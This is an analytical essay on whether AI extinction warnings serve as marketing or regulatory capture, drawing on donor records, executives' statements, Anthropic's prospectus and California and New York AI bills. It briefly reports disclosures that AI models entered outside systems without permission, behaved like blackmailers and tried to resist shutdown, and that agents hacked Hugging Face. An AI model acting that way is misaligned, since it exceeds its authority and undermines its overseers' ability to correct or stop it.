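David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a political accusation in November 2025. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with a billion dollars of "propaganda money", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

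Open Philanthropy replied that technology had drastically improved human life, that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it also posed "some unprecedented risks", which leaders across the political spectrum recognised. It described its work as thoughtful and nonpartisan. In the statement Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy disputed what the money was for but not the billion-dollar figure, which it had little reason to contest because its grants are public.

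The poll is poor evidence for Sacks. In the same survey, Stanford's AI Index reported, Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as gloomy as Americans, though few of the grants went to the Netherlands. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, raised another good objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the danger the billionaires discuss. The Tarbell stories weaken that objection a little, because some of the donors' money paid for coverage of ordinary worries, but sixteen reporters are too few to explain why most Americans are uneasy about AI.

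Sacks also made the network sound more unified than it is. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate groups, and they disagree about what to do. Some want a moratorium, while Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research at AI companies. Stop AI, one of the most extreme groups, has blockaded OpenAI's offices with almost no money. Weiss-Blatt describes it as a loose group of volunteers outside the funded network, and in 2024 one of its two organisers was living in a homeless shelter.

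### Whether the sums are large

The donors have spent far less than the industry. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* cites the Financial Times on a "$3 trillion AI building boom", nearly 2,000 times Weiss-Blatt's highest total. Most of that money goes on chips, buildings and power rather than on persuading people that AI is safe, so marketing is a fairer comparison. The Information reported that OpenAI alone spent about $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, more than Weiss-Blatt's highest total for the whole movement over ten years.

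The donors could have been important despite the industry's larger budget, because a small sum can have a large effect where nobody else is paying. They concentrated on the few hundred people who advise governments, run research centres or write about AI for a living, while companies sell AI to everyone. A few million dollars was enough to put fellows in the offices of the senators who mattered most.

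Money for work on present harms is scarcer. Gebru started DAIR in 2021 with $3.7 million. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced a coalition called Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people. That is about $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. Governments and universities also fund work on present harms, so the real gap may be smaller. But critics are right that it has been easier to get a grant to study extinction than to study facial recognition.

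The first grant did not necessarily come at the expense of the second. Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare, so the money is more likely to have been diverted from those. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this complaint in 2023, calculating that half a billion dollars spent on malaria could have saved 100,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. This is a serious objection to the donors' priorities if the risk from AI is negligible. But if their money reduced the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, it saved about 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Pinker's objection therefore depends on the claim that the risk is exaggerated.

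### Whether belief came before the money

Turing and Good wrote about machines taking over decades before anyone offered grants for work on the subject, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger before Thiel's first gift. Thiel's later views also make it unlikely that he paid for Yudkowsky's opinions. In a 2025 lecture, he named Yudkowsky as the sort of person who might be the Antichrist, because Yudkowsky wants to stop AI.

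Weiss-Blatt herself collected some of the best evidence that effective altruists believed in the danger before the large grants. In a 2024 article she quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who wrote in 2012 that people who start thinking about effective altruism often come to believe existential risk is among the most important causes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered to him only because it drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public.

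She calls this a bait-and-switch, in which the movement attracted people with malaria nets and then moved them on to AI. Several former insiders she quotes felt misled in this way, and it's a fair complaint about the movement's honesty. But the leaders kept quiet about AI because they thought it would put off newcomers and donors, which counts against the donor claim. People trying to please donors would have chosen a different belief. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group in the movement, explained in 2018 that it was "just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

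The grants did come before widespread public attention to extinction risk, as the donor claim predicts. But donors had been paying for AI risk work since Thiel's first gift in 2006, and extinction became front-page news only in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The money probably mattered most by funding organisations that had staff, reports and an open letter ready when journalists and politicians suddenly wanted someone to talk to about AI.

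### Whether money changed anyone's conclusions

Donors often pay for research into dangers that haven't arrived. The Gates Foundation helped start the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017 to develop vaccines against future epidemics, and by early 2020 the coalition was funding work on Covid vaccines. Foundations also pay for a good deal of climate research and campaigning. Few people think this funding shows that pandemics or climate change are made up, although oil companies and their allies have suggested as much about climate change. Berger argues that philanthropy suits problems that governments are slow to take up and that have no paying customers.

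The tobacco industry is an example of corrupt research funding. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood the public with talk of future risks. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the others.

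Someone could do the same for AI by collecting papers that estimate the risk, recording who funded each, and checking whether those funded by Coefficient Giving or Tallinn report higher numbers. Comparing the same researchers' estimates before and after their first grant would be a better test, since donors choose people who already agree with them. Other evidence of influence would be funders dropping researchers after reassuring results, or emails in which funders asked for more alarming ones. The published records show neither, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear there.

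Some of the work that Open Philanthropy funded has suggested that the risk from AI is low. It supported the 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and one of the winners argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of turning out deceptive by default. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy was funding, before they wrote that stories of AI doom are unfalsifiable. Coefficient Giving has since more than doubled its support for Epoch.

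These examples make it hard to believe that the funder simply pays for alarming conclusions, but they are only examples, and $225,000 is a very small part of its budget. Grants could also select for belief, as investment may among founders, because a researcher who decides the danger is negligible will probably leave the field, while one who thinks it is enormous will apply for another grant.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

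Some of the donors stood to profit from AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

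These ties don't clearly push a donor in one direction. An Anthropic shareholder gains if warnings make Anthropic look powerful or responsible, and loses if they persuade a government to stop AI development. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a moratorium in 2023, so at least one early investor supported a policy that could have cost him a large amount of money. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so they can no longer profit from it.

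Much more money is on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion each:

7 × $3.7 billion × 0.8 ≈ $21 billion

That estimate was made when investors valued Anthropic at about $183 billion. In June, Fortune reported a valuation of $965 billion. If the founders' wealth rose in proportion, the pledge would be worth about $109 billion. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that other employees have pledged shares worth billions and that the company is matching those pledges. Pirate Wires (2026) expects much of the new money from Anthropic and OpenAI to pass through Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, two organisations with roots in effective altruism.

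Future donations can't explain the warnings of 2023, but they could affect the field's independence from now on. Berger insists that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and not all the future donors act only to protect the value of their shares, since over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July asking the White House to slow their companies down. But Redwood, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, helped OpenAI investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic's staff end up funding much of Redwood's work, outsiders will want to know whether Redwood is as critical of Anthropic after a similar incident.

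## What AI company leaders said before and after they had companies

If AI companies warn of extinction in order to sell AI, their leaders should have started warning only once they had AI to sell, and should warn more loudly when they need money. Statements with known dates mostly show that the leaders started earlier. There is better evidence that they warned more loudly when they needed money, at least while the companies were small.

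### Warnings before anyone sold AI

In a 1951 BBC talk, Turing imagined keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. The computer industry barely existed. (Ferranti delivered one of the first computers ever sold that February, and Turing wrote the programming manual.)

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who studied feedback and control, warned in the journal Science in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want. Arthur Samuel, who worked for IBM and had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. At about that time IBM, one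 of the first companies with a lot of computers to sell, found that the idea of electronic brains frightened its customers. It thought this fear was bad for business, so it cut back its AI research and spread the message that computers do only what people tell them.

Good gave a similar warning in his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing at book length about how to give such a machine safe goals. His institute depended on donations, so he benefited if donors were worried, but he had no product to sell.

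The worry then took years to reach the industry. In May 2011 Tallinn, who later helped fund Anthropic, said that Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to alert him to the problem. He added that the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it, according to notes that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's view that the industry imposed the extinction story.

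The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He said the idea that the concern is a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concern is decades old, but that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. He was right to add this caveat, because a company can advertise with an old fear as easily as with a new one. The leaders' own records therefore matter more than Turing's.

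### Amodei in 2013 and afterwards

Alexander says that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main example is a conversation on October 27, 2013 about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science.

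Open Philanthropy's 62-page transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) doesn't quite support Alexander's wording. Amodei spent much of the conversation doubting Yudkowsky's fears. He discussed systems that learn to classify what they see, in ways nobody fully understands, and was sceptical that an AI built with such methods would necessarily be dangerous. Anthropic now builds its models with methods of this kind.

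MIRI's 2014 list of the disagreements includes two more. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that optimises for smiling faces instead of happiness and covers the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that only answers questions. But Amodei readily agreed that an error in a system that rewrites itself could distort its purpose. He also thought people would rally behind safety fairly easily, and pointed out that NASA takes the risk from asteroids seriously.

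So Amodei took the subject seriously before he had any job in AI, which is evidence against the strong sales claim. But he was not yet giving the warnings he gives now. He became more alarmed as AI improved and also as his stake in it grew, and the dates alone can't show whether the progress or the stake explains the change.

In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He also feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted by Alexander, Amodei later hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar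 to NATO. In Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

That account relies on one man's memory of an old quarrel. If it is accurate, Brockman didn't see Hedley's talk of a catastrophic race as a way to raise money.

Since then Amodei's public emphasis has shifted between AI's benefits and its dangers. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good life could be if AI goes well, partly because he disliked his reputation as a doomer. By September 2026 he was warning that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called his remedies relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work.

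### Altman, Musk and the OpenAI emails

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and OpenAI was founded ten months later. Emails published in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how close together the warning and the company were.

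In 2014 Musk publicly called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and compared developing it to summoning a demon. On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed him to say that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from building AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent a plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. That November Musk advised announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

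Private emails are usually better evidence of belief than public statements, but these went to Musk, a billionaire who feared AI and whose money Altman wanted. Musk later accused Altman in a lawsuit of "preying on" that fear. If the accusation is true, Altman used fear of extinction and a promise of safety to get a donor who was already frightened to fund a nonprofit laboratory. That is quite different from persuading an ordinary customer or investor that a chatbot must be powerful because it is dangerous.

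An email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017 is better evidence that they were sincere, though not that Altman was. They told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control of an AGI, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding them until they committed to remaining a nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever weren't acting selflessly, since they also wanted to keep control of OpenAI. But people who talked about dangerous AGI only to please a donor are unlikely to have used that danger to argue against giving him control.

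Altman's later statements are harder to fit to a simple account. In January 2023, the month Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment, he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". At a Senate hearing that May, Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world. If Altman thought that talk of extinction was good advertising, he passed up an excellent opportunity to use it at the hearing, although he signed the one-sentence statement two weeks later.

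By November 2023 Sam Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only specific harm he mentioned was disruption to the labour market. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) treats alignment as a problem to solve on the way to cheap and widely available superintelligence. In 2026, as Noah Smith observed, Altman pushed for a pause less than Amodei or Musk did.

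Musk has been more consistent about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. He invested in DeepMind, helped found OpenAI to compete with it, and left OpenAI's board in 2018. He registered his company xAI about two weeks before signing the March 2023 letter that asked everyone to pause. A critic can fairly say that a pause would have helped him catch up. According to Legum, Musk said this September that when people from his rivals Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "we should believe them". Still, he was giving similar warnings in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote.

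### The founders of DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg has the clearest early record of the three. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends by discussing how a superintelligent machine might come close to absolute power, and argues that people could avert disaster by preparing. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small, secretive company with nothing on sale, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

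Hassabis made fewer early statements. But when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. The board had little effect, but such restrictions don't usually make a company more attractive to a buyer.

### What richer companies said

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared these founders with the heads of the largest technology companies. He reasoned that if warnings of extinction were good for business, the people making the most money from AI would be giving them too, but he found that they were not.

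| Executive | Company | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang, then chief executive | Nvidia | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) |
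| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | The downside is that humanity at some point "loses control" of the technology (2023) |

Lovely found that only Musk, among the current heads of the biggest companies, had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Pichai is a partial exception, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement. Huang compared Nvidia's products to kitchen appliances while the company's value rose about eightfold in two years, from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

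Lovely also cites a 2014 dinner described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg invited Musk and brought along Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to stop talking about the danger. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. This is unusually direct evidence that an executive thought the warnings would hurt his business, because it concerns what he thought rather than what he said to the public.

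Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups promoted the claim that worry about AI is a "psyop" run on behalf of big technology companies. Johnston runs a group that criticizes AI companies, so he isn't neutral. But some people in the industry apparently don't think the warnings are good for sales, since it would be strange for them to attack the warnings if they did.

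A weakness of Lovely's comparison is that Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and cash in 2023. Startups with neither may need a grander story. A post on the forum LessWrong offers a fairer comparison, between startups, by listing companies that don't advertise doom. One is the French company Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023, about a month after it was founded. Its chief executive dismisses talk of extinction. (The post also lists xAI, which is a mistake, given what Musk says.) Like LeCun, Mistral's founders raised money without the warnings, though they might have raised more with them.

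### Whether the warnings follow the fundraising

The same post argues that if extinction warnings were marketing, they would be loudest when a company was raising money, but that Amodei published his most optimistic essay in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. The New Republic's example supports the opposite conclusion, since Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after he published a much darker essay in January 2026.

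Neither date proves much. Suppose a company raises money every six months, or 182 days, and its leaders publish a dozen warnings on random dates. The probability that at least one warning comes within the seventeen days before a funding round is

1 − (1 − 17/182)¹² ≈ 69%

A coincidence like the one in The New Republic is therefore more likely than not, even without planning. The timing of the essay in the LessWrong example is compatible with hype in general, since promising cures for most diseases is a good way to attract investors, but not with the idea that Anthropic relies on fear. To test the timing properly, someone would have to collect every major statement and every funding round, and have readers who don't know the dates score how alarming each statement is. Nobody seems to have done this.

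### Fear as seed money

Critics can reply that fear helped these companies at the start, when they needed believers, and that their leaders softened their warnings once they had something else to offer. This is a stronger argument than the timing of a few essays, and the record supports much of it.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had early backers who were afraid of AI. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis and Legg got to know Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Musk was OpenAI's most important early donor. Anthropic's first two large funding rounds relied on Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. OpenAI's mission also helped it hire. In 2015 it recruited researchers who had much larger offers from Google and Facebook, and in a 2016 email about becoming less open, Sutskever wrote that sharing research was useful "for recruitment purposes". Openness isn't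 the same as fear of AI, but the founders were plainly aware that their ideals attracted staff.

Much larger sums then came from companies whose leaders were not worried about extinction. OpenAI raised roughly $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced $10 billion more in 2023. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Nadella and Bezos could see that the models were valuable without believing that AI might cause extinction. Fear probably helped raise the first few hundred million dollars, which may have been essential, but there is little sign that it raised the billions.

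Altman fits the critics' account best. He warned of the danger in 2015, when he wanted Musk's help, and sounded much more cheerful by 2024, when OpenAI needed customers and feared regulators. But he might have been sincere and changed his tone under pressure from lawyers and investors, or because ChatGPT's obedience reassured him. Colleagues who knew him well were unsure of his motives in 2017, so it would be rash for an outsider to be certain of them now.

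Amodei fits the profit explanation less well. He had no company to fund in 2013, and his warnings became more alarming in 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and already had billions in revenue. A critic could answer that fear had become profitable again. That might be true, but the critic would need evidence other than the warnings themselves to show when fear is profitable.

Another reading of the early record is more damaging, even though it accepts that the founders were sincere. In a May 2015 email, Altman argued that AI was coming anyway and that better people should build it first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Vitalik Buterin objected to a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate the world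 with AI, since both plans rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. If he is right, the founders' fear was real and has served for eleven years as an excuse to race.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Warnings about AI are more credible when the people making them give up money or risk losing it. Alexander mentions Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit for alignment research and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about 50%. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement, but OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it, so he didn't have to give it up. Axios reported that Coxon gave up his equity, while Alexander says only that he "likely" gave up millions.

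Uncertainty about how much the three gave up does little to weaken the evidence that they were sincere, because all of them left well-paid jobs they could have kept. It matters more that they were employees. What they gave up shows what they believed, and perhaps what many of their colleagues believed, but their former employers kept building AI.

The leaders themselves have given up less. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over disagreements that included safety, but then became a billionaire by founding a competitor. Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release an early version of Claude is a better example of giving something up, because leaders who used fear only as advertising would have released it. Anthropic had finished that version before ChatGPT appeared and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained the public lead that Anthropic might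 have had.

Two Anthropic researchers, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, repeated Coxon's warning this September while still working at the company. Marks, who leads a team on supervising advanced AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction" and that commercial pressure is one reason they continue. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) both treated the warnings as a problem for the coming share sale. The Semafor article also raised the question of how lawyers would describe the risk.

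### The securities filing

On October 26, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling them shares. It says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A draft had used the same words a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The filing also acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

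American law lets investors sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important. This discourages false reassurance but does little to discourage excessive warnings, so lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong. Legal protection is also an odd reason to disclose a risk of extinction, since no shareholder would survive to sue. The sentence about humanity is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders think extinction likely. It is slightly better evidence that the concern exists inside the company, because former employees could contradict that statement of fact.

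The length of Anthropic's risk section overstates how much it warns about AI, because many of the words concern the company's dispute with the Pentagon, its enormous computing bills and other ordinary business risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 38 out of more than 250, or about 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and that Meta's had 15,600.

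Some of the disclosures are more specific, and outsiders may be able to check them. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had entered real outside systems without permission during security tests, though it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. It said that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also warned that it may become worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors might infer that the models are very clever, which would help Anthropic's sales pitch, but they could just as easily infer that the company will face lawsuits it can't insure against.

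Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mowshowitz worries a lot about extinction, so he may have expected more than any prospectus would contain. But if fear attracts investors, Anthropic should have used it most in a document written for them. Amodei instead made his most frightening prediction, about the takeover of the internet, in a public essay the month before.

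The founders' letter in the same filing supports the critics' case more than the risk factors do. The founders tell prospective shareholders that Anthropic is "deeply values-driven" and that they started it largely so that people could benefit from AI without suffering the harm it might do. Ortutay writes that the company presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. Investors who accept this can buy shares in a dangerous technology and feel that they are making it safer, much as Musk could when he funded OpenAI.

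## Lobbying records and the charge of regulatory capture

According to the regulatory capture claim, fear of AI could also make money for AI companies by leading to rules that keep out competitors. Outsiders can check this more easily than they can check what executives believe, because lobbying leaves letters, testimony, draft bills and election filings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned of extinction but have lobbied quite differently, and neither has mostly asked for rules that would crush small rivals.

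### Stigler, Yandle and Andreessen

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies with a lot to gain also usually lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's paper never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

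According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, Stigler overstated his case. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is more useful for AI. Peltzman argues that even a rule that makes people safer can protect big companies. For example, drug makers must prove that their products are safe and effective, and large firms can pay for the trials far more easily than small ones.

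Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules that enrich somebody often have other supporters with moral reasons. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Neither group had to lie, or even talk to the other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called this a "crude theory" that reflected a brief time in government.

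Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups, applied the model to AI on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence extinction statement. In an essay of nearly 7,000 words, he told people to stop "freaking out", as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers, he wrote, were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from startups and free software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. Peltzman uses the same rules as an example.

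Andreessen's firm would lose money if regulation hurt startups, so his own argument has a bootlegger's interest behind it too.

### How to recognise capture

Suppose that following a law costs every AI company the same $10 million a year, an invented figure. The burden on each company is then

burden = cost of compliance / revenue

If complying with a law costs every company $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with revenue of $10 million pays all of it. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing, and no company that has to comply pays more than 2%. A company that wanted to use the law against small rivals should therefore ask for expensive duties, such as licences, and resist exemptions. It should also support such a law when a legislature is about to pass one.

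A company that sincerely fears extinction should instead accept strict rules on itself, whether or not they hurt anyone else. One that mainly wants to be left alone should resist any rule that binds it, even if its leaders give alarming speeches.

### OpenAI's licence

Altman's May 2023 proposal is the best evidence for the capture claim. At the Senate hearing where Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning to him, Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. OpenAI was then the industry leader, and licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out.

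But Altman also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote the following week that less capable models should need no licences or audits. Although a small company that trained an unusually capable model would still have needed a licence, this exemption was an odd thing to offer if the aim was to get rid of small companies.

OpenAI wanted lighter rules in Europe. In 2022 it told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system", according to documents obtained by TIME. That label would have brought strict duties under the planned AI Act. The version of the act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

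Two years after proposing licences, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a powerful model. OpenAI had a much larger business to protect by then than in 2023, so it would be odd for him to turn against licences at that point if he had wanted them as a barrier to competitors. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may never have expected Congress to take up the idea. Either way, OpenAI was no longer seeking the barrier that critics had accused it of wanting.

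### The California and New York bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American bill to put serious duties on developers because of catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster.

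If AI companies had been using fear to get expensive rules, they should have supported California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. So did Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom worked for companies that opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected startups.

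Anthropic's conduct was more mixed. It first asked for changes, objecting mainly to letting the state punish a company before any harm had happened, and legislators removed much of what it disliked. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. Anthropic did not appear to be campaigning for expensive rules, but its support was also weaker than one might expect from a company that thinks AI could cause human extinction.

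State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would apply to the largest AI companies, and the final law limits its main duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047. Lawmakers had dropped a requirement for outside audits, and AI News' *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praising the new bill's "legislative restraint". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

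Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemption for startups. OpenAI did not endorse it, and instead asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements. One reason for suspicion is that SB 53 cost Anthropic very little. The company already published a safety policy and reports on its models, and in its endorsement it welcomed the law holding competitors to the same standard. If Anthropic was trying to raise anyone's costs, the target was Meta or xAI, which could afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic could.

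New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, imposes similar duties, and its final version has the same $500 million revenue threshold. When the legislature passed an earlier version in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Bores and his co-sponsor disputed this because the bill covered only developers that spent enormous sums on training. A company seeking regulatory capture would have had little reason to raise that objection, whether or not it was correct.

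The two companies have continued to disagree about state laws. In 2026, Anthropic backed an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's wording and suggested following Illinois instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark had just published an essay comparing AI to a mysterious creature that people should fear appropriately.

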